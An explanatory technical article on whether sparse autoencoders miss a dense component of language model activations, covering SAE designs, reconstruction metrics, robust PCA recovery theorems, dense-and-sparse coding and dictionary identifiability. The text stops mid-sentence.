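# Do sparse autoencoders leave a dense part of language model activations unexplained?

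## What sparse autoencoders reconstruct, and what "dense" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their answers, train SAEs hoping that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a part of speech. The sum never matches the original state exactly. One possible reason is that language models keep part of their state in a "dense" form, which a method built on sparsity is bound to handle badly. Whether this is right depends heavily on what "dense" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

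### Activations, features and the sparsity assumption

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2, a small and much-studied model from 2019, and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. Most activations in SAE research come from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector that first represents it) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads this sum and adds its own output to it, so anything one layer passes to a later one must be in the residual stream.

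Individual neurons in a network rarely respond to only one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and attributes this to superposition. A feature is a property that the model represents. Under superposition, the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular.

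This works only if few features are active at once, so that their overlaps stay small and one can tell which features produced a given activation. If thousands were active together, the overlaps would swamp the signal. Recovering the features means finding a long list of strengths from a much shorter vector, which is impossible in general. Bricken and colleagues explain that it becomes possible only because nearly all of the strengths are zero. The method therefore assumes that the model itself represents features sparsely. That could be true of most of what a model represents while the same vector also contains something that isn't sparse.

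### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$, but $\sigma$ leaves nearly all of its entries at zero and none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by its strength, the matching entry of $f(x)$, then adds up the results and a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. A latent is one entry in this dictionary. It consists of a strength that changes from token to token and a fixed direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for what the SAE learns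 and "feature" for what the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction matters because an SAE can miss some features and learn latents that don't match any.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a two-part loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The function $S$ penalises descriptions that use too many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The two terms conflict because, with a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser description is usually less exact. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

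SAEs differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The original recipe sets negative entries to zero (the ReLU function) and penalises the L1 norm, which is the sum of all the strengths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) scaled up TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest latents on each token and zero the rest, with no sparsity penalty in the loss. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latents across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token may use a single latent and another more than 80. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which zero each latent below its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly.

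The method used to enforce sparsity affects the error. An L1 penalty falls on the strength of the latents as well as their number, so training pushes the strengths below their correct values. Part of the resulting SAE's error comes from this shrinkage and isn't evidence about how the language model stores information. Under all of these methods, an SAE can add only the constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ on every token without using any latents. A direction whose strength varies from token to token can be reconstructed only by using some of the few latents active on each token, even if that direction matters on every token.

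### Measuring what is left over

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per token. It equals the sum, over all latents, of the share of tokens on which each one fires. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, while one that fires on one token in ten thousand adds only 0.0001. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200.

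For accuracy the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting $\bar{x}$.

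Suppose four tokens have the two-entry activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The mean is (0, 0), and each activation is at a squared distance of 100 + 1 = 101 from it. An SAE that reconstructs the first entry exactly and always outputs 0 for the second has a squared error of 1 on every token, so its FVU is 1/101, or about 0.01. It explains about 99 per cent of the variance, but its reconstructions contain no information about the second entry.

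FVU also doesn't account for how the language model uses its activations. To measure that, researchers replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the later layers on it, and record how much the next-token cross-entropy rises. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a rise means worse predictions. Lieberum and colleagues treat this rise as their main measure of accuracy and FVU as secondary.

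Some papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage of "loss recovered", where replacing the activation with zeros counts as 0 per cent and the untouched model as 100. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their own SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2 per cent on this scale. But with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The same error can look negligible by one measure and large by another, so a claim that SAEs "miss" something needs to specify the measure.

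Good scores do not prove that an SAE has found the model's features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction, but it would be useless for interpretation. Whether an activation has a sparse description therefore depends on how large the dictionary can be.

### Principal components

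Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the directions along which data vary most. It subtracts the mean from the activations and computes their covariance matrix, which records how every pair of entries varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components. They are perpendicular to each other, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. The first principal component (PC1) has the largest variance. In the four-token example, PC1 lies along the first entry and has 100/101 of the variance. No fixed set of $r$ directions reconstructs the activations more accurately than the top $r$ components. An ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer acts much like PCA, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, points out. An SAE can instead pick a different handful of directions for each token, from a dictionary with far more directions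 than the activation has entries.

Real activations can be nearly as lopsided as the toy ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten models and found between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance along PC1. They also wrote FVU as a weighted average. If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

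In the example, $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is 0 and $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is 1, which gives 1/101 again. When $w_1$ is close to 1, the overall score mostly measures reconstruction along a single direction.

### Three things that researchers call dense

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Density in this sense is a property of a trained SAE, measured by counting how often each latent fires. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that in SAEs with about 131,000 latents, under 0.06 per cent of them, or fewer than 80, fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Many dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

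A low-rank dense component is part of the activations themselves, whether or not an SAE has been trained on them. In a matrix of activations with one row per token, this component is dense because it is present in most rows, and low-rank because it points along only a few directions. Position in the text is a plausible example, since every token has one and a model could represent it along the same direction throughout. Robust PCA searches for this kind of component by splitting a data matrix into a low-rank matrix and a matrix with few nonzero entries.

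An SAE often represents such a component with a few dense latents, but Delisle and Tan found SAEs that represent PC1 with dozens of partly aligned latents. Counting dense latents is therefore an unreliable way to count dense directions.

A diffuse dense component is nearly the opposite in shape, since it spreads over many directions and has no sparse description. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation as

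$$x = \sum_i w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

where the $y_i$ are feature directions and few of the strengths $w_i$ are nonzero at once. Their $\text{Dense}(x)$ might be Gaussian noise or features that the model represents in some nonlinear way, but by assumption it does not fit into a low-dimensional subspace. That makes it a different object from the low-rank matrix in robust PCA, although the two go by the same name.

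*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) combines the two kinds in a toy model of an activation, $h = a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is a fixed direction and $g$ is Gaussian noise spread evenly over $k-1$ others. The term $a v_1$ has rank one and needs only one latent. Suppose the noise covers 1,000 directions, and the dictionary contains each of these and its opposite. An SAE that picks the 64 largest entries on every token then captures about a third of the noise variance and leaves two thirds in the error. If the activation were instead a sum of 64 features out of the same 1,000, the same 64 latents would capture all of it. Widening the dictionary reduces the error on noise, but slowly. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as a possible reason their SAEs' error seemed to level off above zero as the dictionaries grew.

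A component can therefore be dense without ending up in the reconstruction error. If a dense latent represents it, the decoder includes that latent's contribution in the reconstruction. An SAE can capture a low-rank component with few latents. One direction needs as few as two latents in the dictionary and one active latent per token, and if the direction carries a lot of variance, the reduction in squared error far outweighs the use of those latents. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3 per cent of the total error lay along PC1, while 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 went unexplained. Only a diffuse component has to end up mostly in the error. Even so, a large error is weak evidence for a diffuse component, because an SAE also leaves an error when its dictionary lacks a feature or when it gets the strength of a latent wrong.

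Whether activations contain a dense component is a separate question from whether that component is what SAEs fail to reconstruct. Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect real structure, which the model uses in its computation. A more sceptical view is that much of the apparent density comes from how people train and score SAEs. A third view, for which Engels and colleagues supply much of the evidence, is that most of the reconstruction error may be features the dictionary has not yet learned and mistakes the SAE introduces, in which case "dense" does not describe the error accurately.

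## Robust PCA and when a sparse and a dense part can be separated

We can claim that activations contain a dense component only if we can separate it from the sparse part, and the separation is meaningful only if just one such split fits the data. Mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly when this holds for robust PCA, the simplest version of the problem. The problem is harder for SAEs because their sparse part is sparse only in terms of an unknown dictionary, and the guarantees for that case are much weaker.

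### Principal component pursuit

Ordinary PCA works well when the data are a low-rank matrix plus a little noise in every entry. A single entry with a large error can ruin it. Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

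The matrix of ones has rank one, and its rows and columns all point along (1, 1, 1). The best rank-one approximation of $M$ points along (1, 0.22, 0.22) instead, because the one large entry dominates the fit. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025), in *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, calculated that in very large matrices combining a rank-one signal with sparse noise, the top eigenvector is unrelated to the signal below a critical signal strength. If the noise has a nonzero mean, the signal can have its own visible eigenvalue over a range of strengths while the top eigenvector still reflects only the noise. The leading principal component of a data set therefore isn't necessarily its low-rank part.

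Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start from

$$M = L + S$$

where $L$ has low rank and most entries of $S$ are zero. The rank of $L$ is unknown, and so are the positions and sizes of the nonzero entries of $S$. One of their examples is surveillance video, with each frame stored as a column of $M$. The static background forms $L$, and the people who walk through it form $S$.

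Together $L$ and $S$ have twice as many entries as $M$, so infinitely many pairs add up to $M$. Principal component pursuit chooses the pair that solves

$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda \|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L + S = M$$

The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. They replace the rank of $L$ and the number of nonzero entries in $S$. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) proposes essentially the same program and notes that the original splitting problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. With the two norms, the problem becomes convex, and a computer can find its minimum efficiently.

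For the matrix $M$ above, let $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. If everything goes into $L$, the quantity being minimized is the nuclear norm of $M$, which is 8. If everything goes into $S$, it is 0.58 × 14, or about 8.1. Splitting $M$ into the matrix of ones and the single 5 gives 3 + 0.58 × 5, or about 5.9, and no other split gives a lower value. This is still true if the 5 becomes 5,000, so principal component pursuit still recovers the matrix of ones exactly, whereas ordinary PCA gets worse as the bad entry grows.

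### Matrices that are both sparse and low-rank

Now suppose that the data consist of the spike alone:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has one nonzero entry, so it is both sparse and rank one. We can set $L = M$ and $S = 0$, or $L = 0$ and $S = M$, or put 30 per cent of it in $L$ and the rest in $S$. Nothing in the data favours any of these. Principal component pursuit still returns an answer, but that answer depends on the $\lambda$ the user chooses. The nonzero entry goes into $S$ if $\lambda$ is below 1 and into $L$ if $\lambda$ is above 1.

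Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that a matrix can have more than one sparse-plus-low-rank split when its low-rank part is itself sparse. Suppose the true sparse part is any sparse matrix $A$ and the true low-rank part is $e_i e_j^\top$, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Their sum is also sparse, so $(A + e_i e_j^\top,\ 0)$ is an equally good split. Massive activations in language models, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, have nearly the same shape as $e_i e_j^\top$.

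The sparse part can cause the same ambiguity. Let $L$ be the $3 \times 3$ matrix of ones, and let the true $S$ have −1 throughout its first column and zeros elsewhere. Their sum has zeros in the first column and ones in the other two. It has rank one, so it would naturally be read as entirely low-rank, with no sparse part. No method could recover the original pair from this sum, because the nonzero entries of $S$ are concentrated in one column, where they can cancel part of $L$ without raising the rank.

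So $L$ must not be sparse, and $S$ must not be low-rank. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure the two dangers with two numbers. One, $\xi$, is small when the row and column spaces of a matrix are far from the coordinate axes. The other, $\mu$, is small when a matrix has few nonzero entries in any one row or column. They prove that $\xi(M)\,\mu(M) \ge 1$ for every nonzero matrix, so no matrix can look perfectly spread out and perfectly sparse at once. They also prove that the convex program recovers both parts exactly, for a suitable range of the weight between the norms, whenever

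$$\mu(S)\,\xi(L) < \tfrac{1}{6}$$

This condition depends only on the positions of the nonzero entries of $S$ and the directions of $L$, not on the sizes of those entries or of the singular values of $L$.

### The exact recovery theorem

Candès and colleagues state the requirement on $L$ as an incoherence condition. Write $L = U\Sigma V^\top$ for its singular value decomposition, where $L$ is $n \times n$ with rank $r$, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. $L$ is incoherent with parameter $\mu$ (a different quantity from the $\mu$ of Chandrasekaran and colleagues) if

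$$\max_i \|U^\top e_i\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n}, \qquad \max_i \|V^\top e_i\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n}, \qquad \max_{i,j} |(UV^\top)_{ij}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{n^2}}$$

The condition limits how much of the low-rank part can be concentrated in any single row, column or entry. A matrix of ones satisfies it with $\mu = 1$, the smallest possible value. For the lone spike, $\|U^\top e_1\|^2 = 1$, so $\mu$ must be at least $n$.

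For $S$, they assume that the set of nonzero positions is equally likely to be any set of $m$ positions in the matrix. The theorem then guarantees that principal component pursuit with

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

returns exactly $L$ and $S$, with probability at least $1 - c\,n^{-10}$, provided that

$$\operatorname{rank}(L) \le \frac{\rho_r\, n}{\mu (\log n)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m \le \rho_s\, n^2$$

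Here $c$, $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are positive constants that do not depend on the matrix. The bound on $m$ allows a fixed fraction of the entries to be wrong by any amount. $\lambda$ needs no tuning because it depends only on the size of the matrix. The proof allows a range of values for it, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is a simple choice. For a rectangular matrix, $\lambda$ is one over the square root of the longer side. The rank bound then uses the shorter side in place of $n$, except in the logarithm, which uses the longer side. With 4,096 rows and a million columns, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the rank can be at most about $21\,\rho_r/\mu$.

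Only the positions of the nonzero entries of $S$ are random in the theorem, but this randomness greatly increases how many nonzero entries $S$ can have. Candès and colleagues calculate that for a $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000$ matrix with a perfectly incoherent $L$ of rank one, the deterministic condition of Chandrasekaran and colleagues allows at most 8 nonzero entries per column. With random positions, the limit rises to a constant fraction of the 10,000. Exceptions in real data are rarely scattered uniformly. A person in a video covers a connected patch of pixels, and unusual values in text tend to occur with particular tokens. A method can still work on such data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

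### What noise does to the guarantee

The theorem also assumes that $M$ is exactly the sum of a low-rank and a sparse matrix. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, add a third term:

$$M = L + S + Z$$

The noise $Z$ may be nonzero everywhere. It may be random or not, and all they assume is that its total size $\|Z\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most some number $\delta$. They relax the program so that $L + S$ only has to come within $\delta$ of $M$. Under the same conditions as before, the estimates $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{S}$ then satisfy

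$$\|\hat{L} - L\|_F^2 + \|\hat{S} - S\|_F^2 \le C n^2 \delta^2$$

where $C$ is a constant. Exact recovery has become an estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to the noise. The factor $n^2$ makes the worst case very loose. With the constants from their proof, the combined error for a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix could be about 18,000 times $\delta$. Their simulations went much better than this and recovered the low-rank part accurately under a wide range of conditions.

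A low-rank dense component belongs to $L$ and a diffuse one to $Z$. The program is not designed to recover $Z$, and the guarantee is useful only if $Z$ is small. If a sizeable part of an activation were diffuse, robust PCA would treat that part as noise rather than as a dense component, and could wrongly assign some of it to $L$ or $S$.

### Why an SAE's sparse part isn't sparse in the activations

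Engels and colleagues mention robust PCA in an appendix on how activations might be built and call it "not directly applicable" to learning an autoencoder. The main obstacle is that robust PCA and sparse autoencoders define sparsity differently.

Robust PCA splits a matrix of activations, with one column per token, into a low-rank part $L$ and a part $S$ that has few nonzero entries in the coordinates of the data themselves. In an SAE, the matrix of latent strengths is sparse, but the reconstruction is the dictionary times that matrix. Suppose that one latent has the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and fires on one token out of a thousand. It has a single nonzero strength, but its contribution to the activations fills a whole column, which in robust PCA's terms is a low-rank matrix with all its nonzero entries in that column. When dozens of latents fire on every token, their sum has hardly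 any zeros. If the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the activation has coordinates, the sum need not have low rank either, in which case it fits neither $L$ nor $S$.

Robust PCA on raw activations would therefore pick out a different kind of structure than an SAE does. It would put into $S$ whatever is large in a few individual coordinates, and nothing in the method would favor features that point in other directions.

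Robust PCA does suit some matrices inside a language model. In *Scatterbrain*, Chen, Dao and colleagues (2021) studied attention matrices, which record how strongly each token in a text draws on each other token. Each entry has its own meaning, and a token may draw on only a few others, so the matrix can be sparse entry by entry. In a four-layer model trained to classify film reviews, robust PCA approximated these matrices better than a sparse or a low-rank matrix alone. The advantage was greatest when attention was neither very concentrated nor very even, cutting the error by up to 95 per cent. Single coordinates of the residual stream have no comparable role for SAEs.

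If the dictionary $D$ is a known, invertible square matrix, multiplying $M = L + DS$ by its inverse gives an ordinary robust PCA problem, $D^{-1}M = D^{-1}L + S$, because $D^{-1}L$ has the same rank as $L$. An SAE's dictionary has many more columns than rows, so it has no such inverse. A dictionary with fewer columns than rows can have a pseudo-inverse $D^\dagger$ with $D^\dagger D = I$, but multiplying by it can still fail to give a low-rank part plus a sparse part. *A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA* (Rambhatla, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows that if $D$ has fewer columns than the rank of $L$, then $D^\dagger L$ can have the highest rank its size allows, in which case the guarantees for robust PCA don't apply.

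### A low-rank part plus a known dictionary

It is better to put the dictionary into the model. Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, did this for traffic on computer networks. Their data matrix holds the load on each link over time. Normal traffic is regular enough to form a low-rank matrix, while anomalies affect few flows at few moments, and a known matrix translates flows into link loads. In the notation used so far, they solve

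$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M = L + DS$$

where $D$ is known and has at least as many columns as rows. With $D = I$ this is principal component pursuit. With $L = 0$ it is the standard problem of finding a sparse code in a known dictionary.

The dictionary introduces a new ambiguity. If one column of $D$ is the sum of two others, using it once has the same effect as using each of the other two once. Both codes are sparse, and they fit the data equally well. The old ambiguity between $L$ and $S$ also becomes more general. If a column of $D$ lies in the column space of $L$, any use of that column can be moved into $L$ without raising the rank. Mardani and colleagues prove that, once the relevant subspaces are fixed, the split is unique exactly when neither ambiguity occurs, meaning that no nonzero matrix in the allowed set of sparse codes gives $DS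 = 0$ and no nonzero $DS$ shares the row or column structure of $L$.

Recovery by the convex program requires further conditions. The theorem of Mardani and colleagues assumes that $D$ has orthonormal rows and that every row and every column of $S$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. It also requires two inequalities, which hold when the rank and $k$ are small, the low-rank part is far from the dictionary part, and small groups of dictionary columns are nearly perpendicular. Nobody can check these conditions directly for a given large matrix, because it is NP-hard to compute how close all groups of $k$ columns are to perpendicular. Mardani and colleagues show instead that certain random matrices satisfy them with high probability.

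The limit on rows matters for SAEs because a row of $S$ holds the strengths of one latent across all tokens, so the theorem limits how often each latent may fire. One of its inequalities requires $k$ to be below $1/(\sqrt{2}\,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is roughly the largest cosine between two dictionary columns. If that cosine is 0.1, the theorem applies only when every latent fires on at most seven tokens in the entire data set. In a million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand fires about a hundred times, and a dense latent fires more than 100,000 times. These are sufficient conditions, and recovery may well succeed far outside them, but the theorem does not guarantee it for the kind of data SAEs work on.

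Rambhatla and colleagues loosen the assumptions by no longer requiring orthonormal rows in $D$ and by limiting the total number of nonzero entries in $S$ instead of the number in each row. For overcomplete dictionaries, they also limit the number in each column, which corresponds to the number of latents active on one token. They applied the method to hyperspectral images, which record the light from each point at many wavelengths, and used the known spectra of a material as $D$ to find where in the image it occurs. The background forms $L$, which has nearly low rank because the spectra of different materials, such as wheat and a steel-and-stone surface, resemble each other. A good low-rank fit therefore doesn't prove that the data contain a separate dense process, since a collection of similar sources can also produce one.

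### Dense and sparse coding

Robust PCA and its extensions use many data points at once, because a rank only makes sense for a matrix. Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, describe each data point separately:

$$y = Ax + Bu$$

The signal $y$ is a vector with $m$ entries. $A$ and $B$ are known dictionaries, $x$ is a dense vector of coefficients, and $u$ is a sparse vector of coefficients with $s$ nonzero entries. If $A$ has few linearly independent columns, $Ax$ is a low-rank dense component. The columns of $A$ may also span many dimensions, which makes this model less restrictive than robust PCA.

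When the positions of the nonzero entries of $u$ are known, whether the split is unique depends on an angle. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis for everything $A$ can produce, and let $V$ be the same for the $s$ columns of $B$ that are in use. The largest singular value of $U^\top V$ is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. The split is unique if

$$\sigma_1(U^\top V) < 1$$

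so that no direction lies in both. The $s$ columns of $B$ must also be linearly independent, and $x$ must have no component that $A$ maps to zero, since such a component would leave no trace in $y$. In practice nobody knows the positions in advance. Tasissa and colleagues drop that assumption at a price: any $2s$ columns of $B$ must then be independent, and the angle condition must hold for the columns in use combined with every other possible choice of $s$ columns.

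Noise can make even a unique split useless. Suppose that $A$ contains only the direction (1, 0), and the active column of $B$ is (0.99, 0.14), about 8 degrees away. The split is unique because only the column of $B$ affects the second coordinate of $y$. But an error of 0.1 in that coordinate changes the estimate of $u$ by about 0.7, and the estimate of $x$ shifts by nearly as much in the opposite direction. The two estimated parts still add up exactly to the observed $y$. The closer the cosine between the two directions is to 1, the larger the amount that a small error shifts from one part to the other.

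Tasissa and colleagues also give a condition that avoids computing the angle. If $\mu$ now stands for the largest absolute entry of $U^\top V$, and $r$ is the dimension of the dense subspace, the split is unique when

$$s < \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}\,\mu}$$

With $\mu = 0.05$, this allows up to 19 active columns for one dense direction, but only one column for 100 dense directions. The bound is conservative. For a single dense direction, $U^\top V$ is a list of at most $s$ numbers no larger than $\mu$, so its largest singular value is at most $\mu\sqrt{s}$, and any number of columns below 400 would be allowed. Either way, a larger dense subspace allows fewer active columns in the sparse part.

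To find the split, Tasissa and colleagues propose the convex program

$$\min_{x,\,u}\ \|Ax\|_2^2 + \|u\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y = Ax + Bu$$

They prove that it recovers both parts with high probability when the rows of the dictionaries are random, $m$ is large enough, and $A$ and $B$ are close to perpendicular. The overlap between $A$ and the active columns of $B$ must be at most $1/(32\,\|x\|_2)$, so the condition is strictest when the dense part is large, which is also when a split would be most interesting. In simulations with 100 columns in $B$, they compared a dense dictionary with $0.1m$ columns to one with $0.5m$. Recovery succeeded in fewer settings with the larger one, which they attribute to the greater overlap between the subspaces.

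### DenSaE and its tests on images

Tasissa and colleagues then used this model to build the dense and sparse autoencoder (DenSaE), which learns $A$ and $B$ from data. Its encoder runs a fixed number of steps of an optimisation algorithm, each of which improves $x$ and $u$ together, whereas an SAE computes its latents in one step. The training objective penalises the squared size of $Ax$ and the L1 norm of $u$.

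They tested it only on images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained versions with 400 dictionary columns and then trained a classifier on the resulting codes. Raising the number of dense columns from 5 to 200 cut the reconstruction loss from 6.83 to 3.04. In the version with 25 dense columns, these made up 6 per cent of the dictionary but 28 per cent of the 50 columns most important for reconstruction. None of the columns most important for recognising the digits was dense. The dense part thus carried much of the image's energy but little information about which digit it showed. When they trained the autoencoder purely for classification, however, some of the most important columns were dense, so this difference depended partly on the training objective.

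Fewer dense filters worked better for denoising photographs. At the highest noise level, the score fell from 23.3 when 1 of the 64 filters was dense to 20.1 when 32 were. The learned dense part captured smooth areas and the sparse part captured edges. This division makes sense for photographs but has no obvious counterpart in text.

Their comparison with ordinary sparse coding matters more for SAEs. At the highest noise level, DenSaE scored 23.3, against 22.8 for a purely sparse network with one fixed threshold for all filters. A purely sparse network that learned a separate threshold for each filter matched DenSaE almost exactly. Tasissa and colleagues found that a few of this network's filters had low thresholds and were active almost everywhere, most were active sparsely, and the rest were never active. The network had learned something equivalent to a dense part, although its design didn't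 include one. Dense latents in language model SAEs could arise in the same way, as a sparse method's representation of a component that isn't sparse. The image experiments make this plausible but can't show that it happens in language models.

Engels and colleagues cite this work as a technique for data of the form they assume for activations, a sparse sum of features plus $\text{Dense}(x)$. They did not try it, but wrote that they looked forward to seeing such combined sparse-dense autoencoders applied to language models. The two models match only for some kinds of dense component. If the dense part can point in any direction, as Gaussian noise can, then $A$ spans the whole space and anything the sparse part produces could equally be dense. Tasissa and colleagues handle such noise with a separate error term, $y = Ax + Bu + e$, as robust PCA does with $Z$. In principle, the dense subspace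 can be almost as large as the whole space: for activations with 4,096 entries and 60 active features, simple counting allows up to 3,976 dense dimensions. But a random direction has more than 98 per cent of its length inside a subspace of that size, so even slight noise would make the split meaningless.

### When the dictionary is unknown

These theorems all assume the dictionaries are known. DenSaE learned its dictionaries, but the theorems do not cover that step. An SAE also has to learn its dictionary from the same activations it is meant to split.

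Learning a dictionary has identifiability problems even when there is no dense part. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) sets out the classical conditions for identifiability and describes them as strong even for data without noise. The key quantity is the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is more than $2k$, no activation has two different codes with $k$ active latents each. The paper also reports a proof that a TopK SAE with zero reconstruction error meets this condition, which makes its features unique up to their order and scale. Real SAEs always leave some error, so the result doesn't apply to them.

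*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn allow a unique sparse code. It also says that finding the right sparse code is difficult even with a fixed and known dictionary, and that an SAE's nearly linear encoder is too simple to do it in general. An SAE could therefore miss the correct split even where one exists. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests the conditions for separation are unlikely to hold in large language models, because strong overlaps between features are probably unavoidable.

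The ambiguity is worse when there is a dense part, because a learned dictionary can absorb it, most simply by including the dense directions as dense latents. The limit on rows in the theorem of Mardani and colleagues excludes this solution, but SAE training normally does not.

The dictionary can also absorb a dense part without using any extra latents. Suppose that the dense part lies along one direction $v$, and that its strength on each token equals the sum of the strengths of the active features. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the dense part is $L = v\mathbf{1}^\top S$, and

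$$L + DS = (D + v\mathbf{1}^\top)\,S$$

An SAE that adds $v$ to every direction in its dictionary reconstructs these activations perfectly, with the same sparse code and no dense latents. The same holds for any low-rank part that is a linear function of the sparse code. Such an SAE would have many latents that partly share a direction, much like the dozens of latents partly aligned with PC1 that Delisle and Tan found. The dense part could be identified from the data if $D$ were known, but an SAE has to learn $D$. The two descriptions then fit equally well and are equally sparse, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

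## The case that the dense component is real structure in the model

The case for a real dense component starts with how the language model uses its activations, which can favour one description over another even when both fit the activations equally well. A model needs some information on every token. For example, the length of the sentence so far helps it predict a full stop. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model might store such information along the same direction in every activation, and that an SAE then learns that direction. On this view, the information is dense because it is always relevant, rather than because of a fault in training.

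An SAE would also represent the dense component wastefully, because each active latent that encodes something present on every token leaves one fewer to encode what is specific to the current token.

### Why one signed direction takes two latents

Suppose that every activation contains a term $a v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $a$ is a number that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Because strengths can't be negative, a latent with direction $v$ can supply only the positive values. But every number satisfies

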